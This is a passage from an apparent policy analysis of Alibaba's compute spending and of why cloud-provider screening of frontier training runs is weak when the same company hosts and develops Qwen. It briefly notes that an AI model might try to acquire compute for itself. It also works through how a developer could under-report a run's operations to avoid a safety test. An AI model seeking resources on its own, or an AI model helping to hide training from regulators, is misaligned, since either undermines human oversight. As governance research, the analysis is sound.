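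Higher spending also doesn't always buy more computing. Capital expenditure in the June quarter was 75% higher than a year earlier, which Alibaba Group attributed partly to higher prices for many chip components. It had also bought more CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, because it expects customers to use more AI agents. CPUs help an agent browse a website or run a program, but they do little of the arithmetic in training a model like Qwen.

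Spending can also swing between quarters with chip deliveries. Xu said the fall between June and September reflected the purchasing cycle, not a strategic retreat, according to *次季經調整盈利遜預期* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper am730. This is plausible, since the September figure was still 60% higher than a year earlier. But it was lower than the 65.1 billion yuan Tencent spent in the same quarter, as 凤凰网's *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (2026) pointed out.

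### The 20-gigawatt target

At Alibaba's annual conference in September 2026, Wu said that Alibaba Cloud would operate more than 20 gigawatts (GW) of data centres worldwide by 2032. New York City uses about 10 GW of electrical power during a summer heatwave, according to HK01. The target gives a rough idea of the size of the buildings and their power supply, but it is a poor guide to computing power because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

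The word "operate" is important. Alibaba can operate a data centre that belongs to another host, so leased capacity can count towards the target.

It is unclear how far Alibaba is from its 20 GW target. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”* reported that Goldman Sachs and other forecasters put its current capacity at about 4–6 GW. HK01 described the target as a tenfold expansion, which would put current capacity at about 2 GW unless the comparison is with an earlier year. Microsoft plans to reach 38 GW by 2032, according to the 钛媒体 article.

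If the higher estimates are right, Alibaba needs another 14–16 GW in about six years, or around 2.5 GW a year. At the pace of the last two quarters, it would spend about 236 billion yuan a year, or about 95 billion yuan ($14 billion) for each new gigawatt. In the United States, a gigawatt of data centre filled with the latest Nvidia chips costs several times as much. Alibaba could make up some of the difference by leasing buildings, using its own cheaper chips and filling part of the space with ordinary servers. Even so, it would probably have to spend considerably more than it does now to reach 20 GW.

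On 17 November Yuan repeated the 20 GW target, but two days later Wu told investors that Alibaba might lower it and that capital expenditure might fall to some extent, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. Wu blamed large changes in computing policy around the world. The United States had just announced new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, and part of the target depends on expansion in regions such as South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*.

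Wu called this a preliminary assessment, so 20 GW is still the official target but no longer a firm one. He was more definite about the next two years, and expects Alibaba's investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, as T-Head increases production. From 2027 onwards, Alibaba expects T-Head to supply most of its new AI computing, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期* (2026). Spending can therefore rise in the short term even if the long-term target is lower, and a lower target makes little difference to whether Alibaba keeps the 380 billion yuan pledge.

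### Where the money comes from

Alibaba's ordinary business doesn't bring in enough cash to pay for this expansion. In the six months to September 2026, its operations produced 38.6 billion yuan in cash, about a third of the 118 billion it spent on long-lived assets.

| Billion yuan | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 22.9 | 15.7 |
| Capital expenditure | 67.7 | 50.5 |
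| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |
| Cash and liquid investments at the end | 474.5 | 487.9 |

Alibaba's reserves rose between June and September despite negative free cash flow, largely because it sold new shares. In August it raised HK$80 billion (about $10.2 billion, or 69 billion yuan at the June exchange rate), which would cover most of the 79 billion yuan cash outflow over the two quarters. Alibaba said all of the proceeds would go into AI, with a focus on infrastructure, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). It also borrowed a net 11 billion yuan from banks in the June quarter, and its cloud customers paid more in advance in the September quarter.

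The shopping business is still the main source of profit. In the September quarter it made 38.9 billion yuan of adjusted EBITA, a measure of operating profit that leaves out interest, tax and some non-cash costs. The cloud segment made 8.8 billion. Alibaba reported a net profit of 64.4 billion yuan, but this depended heavily on a 73.3 billion gain from interest and investments, mostly because the shares it owns in other companies had risen in value. That rise doesn't provide cash for chips unless Alibaba sells the shares.

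饶 reported that Wu expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028 and has said AI computing can pay back its cost within three years. Alibaba can afford to wait. It had $32.9 billion more in cash and liquid investments than debt, according to the German investor article *Alibaba-Aktie* (2026). But the plan depends on outside customers paying for most of the new machines, so Alibaba has a strong reason not to keep too many for itself.

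### How much of the cloud's revenue comes from inside the group

The cloud segment's revenue was 61 billion yuan in the September quarter. About 47 billion came from outside customers, according to *Alibaba-Aktie*, so about 14 billion, or 23%, came from the rest of Alibaba.

The 47 billion figure is second-hand, as the article took it from an account of the earnings call. Alibaba's results announcement gives growth rates of 53% for total cloud revenue and 64% for external revenue. Given those rates and the 47 billion figure, total revenue a year earlier was about 39.9 billion yuan and external revenue about 28.7 billion, so internal revenue was about 11.2 billion. Internal revenue would then have grown by 25% to reach 14 billion. That is believable for a group that was using more AI, but other splits would also fit the published growth rates, so this check doesn't prove that 47 billion is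 right.

When a group adds up its segments' revenue, it subtracts their sales to one another to avoid counting them twice. Alibaba Group subtracted 18.3 billion yuan for all its segments in the June quarter, so the cloud segment can't have sold more than that to the others. An internal figure of 14 billion yuan for the following quarter is plausible given that limit.

External revenue also includes sales of computing equipment. About 37 billion yuan of it was recurring, mainly from cloud use, subscriptions and software renewals, according to Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026). The other 10 billion or so must be largely equipment sales, which are weak evidence of who uses the machines in Alibaba's own data centres. Excluding that 10 billion, the group's own businesses account for about 27% of the cloud's revenue from services.

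Alibaba counts revenue as external when it comes from a company outside its consolidated accounts, even if Alibaba owns part of that company. For example, it owns a minority stake in the payments company Ant Group but doesn't consolidate it, so anything Ant pays for cloud services would presumably count as external.

### Why 14 billion yuan is not Qwen's computing bill

The 14 billion yuan covers Alibaba's shops, maps, films and games as well as Qwen, and the company doesn't publish how much of it comes from the laboratories.

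It doesn't publish its internal prices either. A company can charge its own divisions the market rate, the bare cost or something in between, and the choice changes how much computing a given amount of revenue represents. Suppose that outside customers pay 37 billion yuan for services and the group's own businesses pay 14 billion:

| Internal price compared with the outside price | Share of computing that the group's own businesses use |
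|---|---|
| Half | 43% |
| The same | 27% |
| One and a half times | 20% |

At half the outside price, for example, 14 billion yuan buys as much computing as 28 billion would outside, which is 43% of the combined 65 billion. The table is only an illustration, since it treats all cloud services as one product, but it shows that the internal share of computing could easily be about 1.6 times the internal share of revenue.

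The 14 billion yuan also excludes much of Qwen's computing. When a carmaker pays to use Qwen through Alibaba Cloud, the payment counts as external revenue, even though the chips are running Alibaba's own model. Exame noted that Alibaba doesn't disclose how much revenue each model brings in. On the March 2026 earnings call, Wu said use of Model Studio, the platform through which customers pay for AI models, had grown sixfold in three months. He expected such sales to become the cloud's largest source of revenue, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q3 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*.

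Alibaba uses chips to develop Qwen in its laboratories, to answer the public through its Qwen app, and to run the model for paying cloud customers. Only the last use brings in external revenue directly, and the published figures don't show how much capacity goes to each.

### What the laboratories' losses reveal

The accounts of AI Labs and Applications, the segment that develops Qwen, reflect the models' actual costs more closely. The segment made an adjusted loss of 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter, up from 3.2 billion a year earlier. The loss narrowed to 10.5 billion in the September quarter, still about three times the loss in the same quarter of 2025. Alibaba attributed the year-on-year increase in both quarters to more investment in AI capabilities and the higher cost of inference for the Qwen app.

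Adding the segment's loss to its revenue gives estimated total costs of 17.2 billion yuan for the June quarter and 14.9 billion for the September quarter. These include salaries, advertising and data as well as computing. If the laboratories pay the cloud for all the chips they use, their computing bill for the September quarter must have been less than 14.9 billion yuan at internal prices. It may have been much less, and serving the app's users may account for a large part of that bill.

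Training a flagship costs little by comparison. The rough estimate for Qwen4-Max was 50 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100s, or 12 million chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for similar chips when it estimated the cost of its V3 model. At that price, the Qwen4-Max run would cost $24 million (about 160 million yuan), or around 1% of the segment's costs in a single quarter. Chips have become scarcer since then, but even at five times the price, the run would cost only about 5% of that quarter's total.

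A flagship run also uses little of Alibaba's power capacity. An H100 uses about 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, so 10,000 of them need around 14 megawatts. That is about 0.3% of the 4–6 gigawatts that outside forecasters think Alibaba has.

Both estimates cover only the main pre-training run. The rest of a new model's development could use several times as much computing, and serving the finished model to millions of people could use even more. But the estimates show that Alibaba could double the size of a flagship's pre-training run without visibly affecting its quarterly results. A regulator who wanted to know whether Alibaba had trained an unusually powerful model would therefore learn almost nothing from its capital expenditure or losses, and would need records of the run itself.

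### Dividing scarce chips

Alibaba's executives have said more about how many chips go to Qwen and to paying customers than about how they decide the split. On the March 2026 call, Wu said that T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February and that more than 60% of them served external customers, according to AllMind. He gave the same share in May, when the total had reached about 560,000. If that share also applied to the roughly 90,000 chips shipped since February, the group's own businesses would have received up to 36,000 of them.

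Wu's count is evidence that Alibaba doesn't reserve its own chips for its laboratories. It doesn't show who gets the best chips, because it gives old and new chips equal weight and excludes Nvidia processors. It is also unclear whether Wu counted a chip as serving an external customer when it ran Qwen for that customer. If he did, the share of chips used for Qwen could be well above 40%.

Revenue growth roughly shows how the balance has changed. When total cloud revenue grows faster than external revenue, spending by the group's own businesses is growing faster than spending by outside customers. MarketBeat (2025) gives the figures for the September quarter of 2025 in its earnings call transcript, AllMind gives those for the following quarter, and Alibaba's results announcements give the two most recent pairs.

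| Quarter | Growth in total cloud revenue | Growth in external cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 34% | 29% |
| December 2025 | 36% | 35% |
| June 2026 | 45% | 45% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 64% |

In the autumn of 2025 Alibaba's own demand was growing faster than demand from outside customers, but a year later outside demand was growing much faster. Equipment sales don't explain the change, since recurring external revenue grew even faster in the latest quarter, by 67%. The most natural explanation is that Alibaba has been giving outside customers a larger share of its new capacity. It could also have cut its internal prices, or its laboratories could have learned to do more with the same chips. The cloud segment has included T-Head since June 2026, so the earlier and later figures aren't strictly comparable.

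Alibaba can't rent out chips while they are training Qwen, and competition for chips will probably increase. Wu expects 2027 and 2028 to be the tightest years for computing in China, HK01 reported. He has also kept his goal of $100 billion a year in external cloud revenue by the 2031 fiscal year, with a profit margin above 20%. External revenue would have to more than triple from the September quarter's pace of about 188 billion yuan ($28 billion) a year.

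But the goal also includes what customers pay to use models, and Qwen is the main model Alibaba sells. If the laboratories fell behind, the cloud would lose one of the products meant to bring in that revenue. Alibaba therefore has a commercial reason to protect its laboratories' chip supply, even when outside customers are waiting for chips.

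## What screening by cloud providers assumes

A government can ask the companies that train powerful AI models about them, but those companies would be reporting on themselves. Provider-side screening brings in a second company, the cloud provider, whose records the government can check against the developer's account. The researchers and officials who developed the idea had mainly American cloud providers in mind. Alibaba is both the provider and the developer of the Qwen models, so screening by its cloud would not bring in a second company.

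### A scheme borrowed from banking

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is an early and detailed proposal for screening by cloud providers. It is modelled on US banking rules, which require banks to identify their customers, find out who really owns them, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to put similar duties on companies that provide large amounts of AI computing.

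Under the scheme, only customers whose training compute reaches a set threshold would face the full checks. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold around the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023, and reviewing it as training methods improved. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate the number of operations from a customer's bill without reading any code or data. Warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the provider time to act. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

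Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rough estimate for Qwen4-Max, which assumes 40 trillion training tokens, is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its main run would have triggered both warnings but stayed just below the threshold. But Egan and Heim note that a developer's total compute can be two to four times what the training run uses, because of experiments and repeated attempts. If the host counted all the compute the Qwen team used, the total would be well over the threshold.

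The identity checks cover the customer's registration, directors, board members and beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The customer would also explain what the computing is for and whether it plans to sublet any of it. The provider would check these answers against government registers and then watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, for example if a customer who said it would run a finished model seems to be training a new one.

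Providers would keep records of the large customers they supplied or refused, but report only those that fit a high-risk profile set by the government. A customer might fit it by appearing on a sanctions list, having unclear funding or strong ties to a "country of concern", or asking for far more computing than the best current models need.

The government could also order a provider to stop supplying a customer. Egan and Heim saw this as a major advantage over export controls on chips, because a provider can end a customer's access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

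Banking also shows that separate companies don't automatically screen each other well. US regulators did little to enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

### Four jobs for the provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expanded this into four roles for the provider. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it preserves information about who used its machines and how much. As a verifier, it compares what customers say with what its systems show. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

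They judged record keeping highly feasible because providers already collect most of the information for billing and maintenance. They thought providers could probably also confirm customers' identities and recognise a large pre-training run. But without seeing the customer's code or data, a provider can't currently check which text a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

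Both papers consider companies that develop models on their own computers. Egan and Heim wrote that it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor and record their internal use, but left the details to further research. They also thought the US president would probably have to create new legal authority for this.

Heim and colleagues were firmer, arguing that a company should not escape the rules by labelling its use "internal provisions" or by failing to identify itself as a customer. They also warned that a provider and developer in the same firm, or in a close partnership, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and called for extra outside scrutiny in such cases. They listed Alibaba among the largest cloud companies but used Google as their example of a company that builds data centres for its own AI products. Like Alibaba, Google both sells cloud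 services and develops AI models. It trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres.

A law along these lines could define the Qwen team as a customer of Alibaba Cloud and require records of everything the team runs. This would close the legal gap, but Alibaba would still be screening one of its own teams.

### The American rule that stalled

In January 2024 the US government proposed a narrower version. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes. The government could also restrict access to American clouds for foreign customers involved in malicious cyber activity.

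The proposal combined duties from two presidential orders. The duty to verify foreign account holders came from an order that Donald Trump signed in January 2021 (US Department of Commerce, 2024). Joe Biden's order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* noted that this definition could cover every sufficiently large model, and that the commerce secretary would set the technical limits later.

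Biden's order itself used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On the estimate above, training Qwen4-Max would have taken about a sixth of that. Even a 10-trillion-parameter Qwen 5, at an estimated 7 × 10²⁵, would have fallen short.

The public could comment on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which undercut the rule's section on AI training but left Trump's own earlier order on customer identity in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finalised it since. In November 2026 the department instead used export controls to restrict the computing power that data centres abroad may provide to Chinese companies.

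Even if the 2024 rule had taken effect, it would have covered Qwen only when Alibaba rented from an American provider or its reseller. It also applied only to foreign customers, so it wouldn't have covered Google's training of Gemini.

### What has to be true for screening to work

The case for screening rests on four premises, although neither paper sets them out in this form:

1. Developers have to rent the capacity they need to train the most advanced models.
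2. The host and the customer are separate parties.
3. The host can see enough to recognise a large training run.
4. The host answers to an authority that wants the information.

Screening by cloud providers assumes that the developer rents computers from a separate company, that this company can recognise a training run, and that an authority is interested in its reports. A developer that owns its computers has no outside host to screen it. When the host and customer are the same company, as with Alibaba Cloud and the Qwen models, the host has no independent reason to be honest about the customer.

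### Developers that own their computers

As Egan and Heim argued, most AI developers would find it impractical to build and maintain their own data centres, but several of the largest would not. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the most advanced research takes place at the biggest cloud companies or in partnership with them.

Screening by cloud providers assumes that a developer rents computing capacity from another company. Alibaba mostly builds its own capacity in China and mostly rents abroad, so the assumption holds only when it trains Qwen on another company's machines. Because Alibaba doesn't disclose where it trains its flagship models, outsiders can't tell whether the assumption holds for any particular one.

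A developer that owns its computers may still depend on an outside supplier that knows roughly how many chips it has bought, as Nvidia does for much of Alibaba's existing hardware. This check is weaker for the Zhenwu chips because their supplier, T-Head, is part of Alibaba. The manufacturer would know how many chips it had delivered, but that number gives only an upper limit on Alibaba's capacity. It doesn't show whether Alibaba used the chips to train a model or to answer shoppers' questions.

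### A customer from the same group

An outside customer who wants 10,000 chips for two months has to request them, sign a contract and pay. Both companies keep copies of the documents, so a false account of the run has to match two sets of records. The host also has its own interests. It loses revenue if it turns the customer away, but it may lose more if it breaks the law for the customer.

The revenue at stake is fairly small. A run the size of Qwen4-Max's would cost a customer an estimated $24 million, less than 0.1% of what Alibaba's cloud earns from outside customers in a year. Even if the price were several times higher, a moderately large fine would make refusing the run the sensible choice.

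The costs are very different when the customer is the Qwen team. If Alibaba Cloud stopped a Qwen run, it could rent the chips to waiting customers, but Alibaba would have a late flagship model, a weaker Qwen app and less to sell to its cloud customers. A fine large enough to make Alibaba refuse a start-up might therefore not change how it treats Qwen.

The Qwen team may well submit formal requests for chips and receive internal bills. But these bills only divide costs within one company, and the same senior managers can change both the requests and the bills.

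Cloud providers are also separate from developers to varying degrees. Heim and colleagues had similar concerns about Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic, because a provider that invests in a developer also wants the developer's training to succeed. But those companies have different boards and sign contracts with each other, while Alibaba Cloud and the Qwen laboratories have the same board and chief executive.

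### What the host can see

Heim and colleagues considered it very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify a host's billing records of chips and hours. Hosts also measure power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some record how heavily each chip is used. The six commercial providers they interviewed said that providers often already collect such data to improve their services. Alibaba has published research and datasets about the jobs on its own clusters.

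Recognising a training run from this information is harder than counting chips. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used data from more than 3,000 AI jobs to distinguish between ten types of model with 95% accuracy. They caution that real clouds are more varied than the research systems, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

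Checking only the largest jobs would greatly reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose a cloud runs 10,000 training jobs and its software gets 5% of them wrong, or 500. In 2024 Alibaba's engineers found that 96.3% of their production training jobs used no more than about 1,000 GPUs. At that share, only 370 of the 10,000 jobs would be larger. If the host checked only those, the same error rate would produce about 18 mistakes, few enough for staff to investigate individually.

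An outside customer might try to avoid detection by splitting a run across several accounts or providers, or by changing its traffic pattern, which would slow the run somewhat. Reinforcement learning also makes runs harder to classify, because it mixes training with inference.

Screening assumes that the host can recognise a large training run. This assumption holds more strongly for Qwen than for any outside customer's model, because Alibaba already knows Qwen's design, training data, token count and test results. But this knowledge doesn't help anyone outside Alibaba. Screening is meant to give a second party information that the developer might prefer to keep private, and here the host and the developer are the same company.

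### Which government is asking

Egan and Heim proposed their scheme for the US government, which would define high-risk customers, receive the reports and punish providers that failed to report. Whether the scheme would work for a Qwen run in China depends on which government wants the information.

The Chinese government can obtain Alibaba's training records. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese companies to assist with intelligence work if directed. It is less certain that Chinese regulators want these records. China already requires online services to verify their users' identities, but those checks don't show whether a user is training a model.

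The US government wants to know how Chinese companies train their best models, but it can't order a data centre in Hangzhou to hand over its logs. Alibaba's use of American chips and its New York listing give the US some influence over the company, but not routine access to its training records. A country such as Malaysia can compel the owner of a data centre on its own territory to hand over records, but it has no similar power over Alibaba's machines in China.

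The premise can therefore hold for one government but not another, even for the same run. Governments also have little reason to share what they learn. Heim and colleagues expected the United States and China to have strong incentives to misuse information from an oversight scheme, since both treat AI as strategically important. Even if Chinese officials had complete records of Qwen's training, other governments might never see them.

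### What self-screening keeps and loses

When Alibaba Cloud checks how its own group's laboratories use its computers, it is self-screening. It still has much of what makes a cloud provider useful to a regulator. It knows what is running, has the records, and physically controls the computers, and its engineers can shut down a Qwen job as easily as an outside customer's. It also has an especially good reason to secure its systems, because anyone who stole the closed weights of Qwen4-Max would have its flagship product.

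When a cloud provider screens its own model development, regulators lose an independent source of evidence. If an outside developer lies about a run, its host can produce records that contradict it, and both companies would have to cooperate to hide the lie. For a Qwen run, Alibaba's management controls what the developer and the host each report, so matching figures from the two don't give a regulator independent confirmation.

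Screening also depends on a credible threat to refuse service, which Alibaba lacks as both host and developer of Qwen. It could announce that its cloud will halt any run that breaks the rules, including Alibaba's own. But the managers who would enforce this are also responsible for releasing the next Qwen model on time, so outsiders have little reason to believe that they would halt a Qwen run.

Self-screening can still catch activity that senior managers don't want, such as an employee using a cluster without permission, an intruder using a stolen account, or a team exceeding its approved budget. Egan and Heim raised the possibility that an AI model might try to obtain computing power for itself. A cloud division that released thousands of chips only after seeing an approved request would be a real obstacle to this. But senior managers want a flagship training run to go ahead, so self-screening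 is weakest for the runs that a compute threshold would single out.

### The same training run in three places

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 for 50 days, and the law requires a safety test for any run above 10²⁵ operations. The developer has used 12 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. To avoid the test, it reports a run of only 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

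If the developer is a start-up renting from Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba can detect the discrepancy from its billing records, because 12 million chip-hours would normally produce about twice as many operations as the start-up reported. The start-up might claim that its chips ran at only about 19% utilisation, or that it used half of them for something else, but Alibaba could test both claims against its data on power and network traffic. Alibaba would also gain little by protecting the start-up. It might even be too willing to refuse service, since the start-up competes with Qwen and would have to tell a rival about its plans.

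If the Qwen team does the same run on Alibaba Cloud, the meters record the same 12 million chip-hours, but Alibaba's management could assign half of them to another project before anyone outside saw the figures. The finished model might not reveal this either. For a model with 71 billion active parameters, a reported total of 8 × 10²⁴ operations would imply about 19 trillion training tokens instead of 40 trillion. That would be believable, since Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. An employee might come forward, but no other company would have records that contradicted the report.

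Now suppose the Qwen team does the run in a hall in Malaysia rented from a local company. If the company also supplies the chips, it has much the same evidence about Qwen as Alibaba had about the start-up. If it provides only the building and electricity, and Alibaba installs its own chips, the company sees less. It would still know that the hall drew about 14 megawatts for 50 days, or around 17 gigawatt-hours, which is good evidence that a large cluster ran almost continuously, but not that it trained a single model.

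The Malaysian owner has no stake in Qwen, but a small owner may depend heavily on a tenant as large as Alibaba and hesitate to report it. The owner also may not know that Alibaba is the tenant, because Alibaba could rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. Foreign law can give the owner a stronger reason to find out. The American rule of November 2026, for example, takes into account the direct customer's ultimate parent company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

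| | Start-up on Alibaba Cloud | Qwen on Alibaba Cloud | Qwen in a rented hall in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could contradict a false report | Alibaba | An Alibaba employee | The hall's owner |
| Their evidence | Bills, power and network data | Any internal records they can reach | Bills if the owner supplies the chips, otherwise mainly power records |
| What the host loses by refusing | A small part of its cloud revenue | Time on its own flagship | A large tenant |
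| Government that can compel the host | China | China | Malaysia |

The same chips and number of operations could produce the same model, with the same risks, in all three places. But only the run on Alibaba's own cloud has no outside company to check it. Customer screening would put the most pressure on start-ups that can't afford their own data centres, and the least on a company with the money and hardware to train much larger models.

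### One accountable company instead of two

A defender of Alibaba's structure could reply that integration makes regulation simpler. When the host and developer are separate, each can blame the other for a failure. The host can argue that it wasn't allowed to inspect the customer's data, and the developer that the host approved the job. Alibaba can't use either excuse. It is also too large and well known to disappear to avoid a regulator, as a shell company might, and it can pay a substantial penalty. Chinese regulators fined it 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its market position.

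This is a good argument about responsibility after an accident. It also applies to honest mistakes, because an integrated company is less likely to misunderstand what its own laboratory is doing and has the authority to correct it. The argument is much weaker when the company deliberately hides a run.

A simple calculation shows why. Breaking a rule pays if

gain from breaking the rule > chance of being caught × penalty

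Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator has an 80% chance of catching a false report with an outside host's records and a 20% chance without them. Without the records, the penalty would have to be four times as large to deter the same lie. Integration therefore strengthens deterrence only if it raises the penalty by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of detection. Alibaba's size makes a very large fine possible. Clear responsibility may make the fine easier to impose, but only after a regulator has found out about the run.

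The reply therefore depends on the regulator having another source of evidence, such as an inspector, a whistleblower or a supplier. For a run on Alibaba's machines in China, it also works better for the Chinese government, which would have one company to hold accountable, than for other governments, which would have no company they could compel and no outside host they could ask.

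## Alibaba as the party that screens, under Chinese law

Chinese law already makes Alibaba Cloud do part of what Egan and Heim wanted from American providers. It has to know who its customers are, keep certain records and help the authorities. But these duties come from laws on cybersecurity, fraud and online content, and they cover customers' identities much more thoroughly than the models those customers train.

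### What a Chinese cloud must check

The main statute is the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017. China's legislature amended it in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendment added an article on AI, raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). It didn't change the duties of companies that run networks, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*.

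China's Cybersecurity Law places its duties on "network operators", a category broad enough to cover Alibaba as both a host and a developer. Under Article 26, operators must obtain a user's true identity before providing certain services and must refuse anyone who won't give it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The services it lists are internet access, domain names, telephone lines, and services such as publishing information and instant messaging, with no explicit mention of cloud computing. China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud explicitly requires the same identity check for server hosting and cloud services.

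Several other articles of the Cybersecurity Law matter to a host:

- Article 23 requires operators to monitor their networks and keep the logs for at least six months.
- Article 27 requires them to respond to security incidents and report them to the authorities.
- Article 30 requires them to give technical help to the police and national security agencies.
- Article 49 requires them to stop, delete and report prohibited information that their users publish.
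- Article 51 requires them to cooperate with lawful inspections.

Six months of logs would cover a 50-day training run and several months afterwards. However, the law requires logs of how the network operated and of security incidents, not a count of chips or computing operations. The content duties are even less relevant to training, because a training run publishes nothing and the duties apply once somebody puts the finished model's output online.

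A company that sells cloud services in mainland China also needs a telecoms licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. To get one, it has to satisfy the ministry about its own finances, staff and security systems. The licence gives the government leverage over the host but involves no check on what customers train.

The fines are small for a company of Alibaba's size. According to CSET, an operator that refuses to correct a failure to check identities, or commits a serious one, can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The maximum is about 0.3% of the 160 million yuan that the main Qwen4-Max run would cost by a rough estimate. The authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence, a much more serious threat to China's largest cloud provider.

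Under Article 20, the new article on AI, the state will support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives officials a legal basis for further rules but doesn't itself require a host or a developer to do anything.

### Renting a large cluster

Alibaba Cloud says customers of Alibaba's Chinese website must prove their identity before they buy or use any cloud resource, and its *Step 1* guide for new customers describes this as a requirement of Chinese law. Individuals can do so through the payment app Alipay or a face scan, according to its *Individual identity verification*.

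The international website is less strict. Customers register with an email address and a telephone number from outside mainland China. Alibaba Cloud says that once they have entered their payment details, they can buy most products in overseas regions without verifying their identity. They must verify it to use certain services in mainland China, sign a contract online or apply for credit. Individuals provide a passport or driving licence, and companies provide a business document from their country of registration. Alibaba Cloud's *Account Center* guide says the review takes about three business days. Companies that plan to buy resources in mainland China go through a separate compliance review, according to Alibaba Cloud.

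Alibaba rents out large training clusters through a service called Lingjun. On both websites, the service is open only to customers on an approved list, who have to apply through a business manager. Alibaba Cloud's *Create a resource group and purchase Lingjun intelligent computing resources*, a guide from March 2026, lists five regions in mainland China and only one abroad, Singapore.

| Customer | Identity check for ordinary services | Extra step for a Lingjun cluster |
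|---|---|---|
| Chinese website | Always, before any purchase | Approval through a business manager |
| International website, buying in mainland China | Identity document for certain services; companies also face a compliance review | Approval through a business manager |
| International website, buying elsewhere | Only in certain cases, such as a credit application | Approval through a business manager; Singapore only |

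The business manager is probably the most important check. Most large customers would need a contract or credit, so they would probably also have to verify their identity, even in Singapore. But the guide doesn't cover what the manager asks or why Alibaba might refuse. After approval, the customer chooses the type and number of servers and the rental period. The published order form has no question about what the customer will train.

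Chip shortages can also keep a foreign customer out, even if Alibaba has no objection to its project. In *Alibaba Cloud*, a short review for a ranking of GPU clouds, Nanos, Nishball and Patel found that modern Nvidia chips such as the H100 weren't readily available for testing in most of Alibaba Cloud's public regions. They concluded that the company concentrates on its home market.

### Knowing the customer without knowing the model

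By verifying a customer's identity, Alibaba learns who will be legally responsible for the account. A biotechnology company that proves its identity and rents 2,000 GPUs could use them to predict how proteins fold or to train a general chatbot, and its business licence would be the same in both cases. To find out which it was doing, Alibaba would have to ask about the project and compare the answer with what the machines were doing.

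Egan and Heim wanted the host to do this, and also to find out who controls the customer. The identity check on the international website requires only one document for a company, and its published instructions don't ask for a list of owners. But under Alibaba Cloud's *PAI灵骏专属条款*, the contract terms for Lingjun, a customer should in principle rent the cluster only for its own use. If Alibaba agrees to let a third party use it, the customer is jointly liable for everything that party does.

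Alibaba's standard contract also limits what the company can inspect. Under the Product Service Agreement (Alibaba Cloud, 2018), Alibaba maintains the equipment and software up to the operating system, while customers are responsible for the applications they install. Alibaba promises not to use or disclose customers' data without permission except to provide the service or to answer a lawful request from the state. Alibaba Cloud's *Security Compliance FAQs* add that the company logs and audits any access a customer has allowed.

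These promises protect a customer's training text, code and finished weights, which are the evidence that would best show what a model is for. They don't prevent Alibaba from counting the chips and hours a customer uses, which it needs for billing. The agreement also lets Alibaba suspend service if it decides, at its own discretion, that a customer's use is "abnormal". Alibaba could therefore stop a suspicious training run under its existing contract, but it couldn't easily read the customer's data to check the suspicion.

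For some servers, Alibaba has also given up the technical ability to see the data customers process. Alibaba Cloud's guide to confidential GPU instances describes machines that encrypt data moving between the main processor and the GPU, and that prevent the host's system software from reading the memory of either. Alibaba can still reset the GPU and see how many machines a customer has rented.

Confidential computing is unlikely to hide a flagship training run at present, because one of its protections stops GPUs from reading each other's memory directly, and large-scale training depends on chips exchanging data quickly. The guide is mostly written for smaller jobs and refers readers to instructions for running a finished language model. If confidential computing spreads to large clusters, hosts will have to rely even more on chip counts, power consumption and timing.

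### The separate duties of developers

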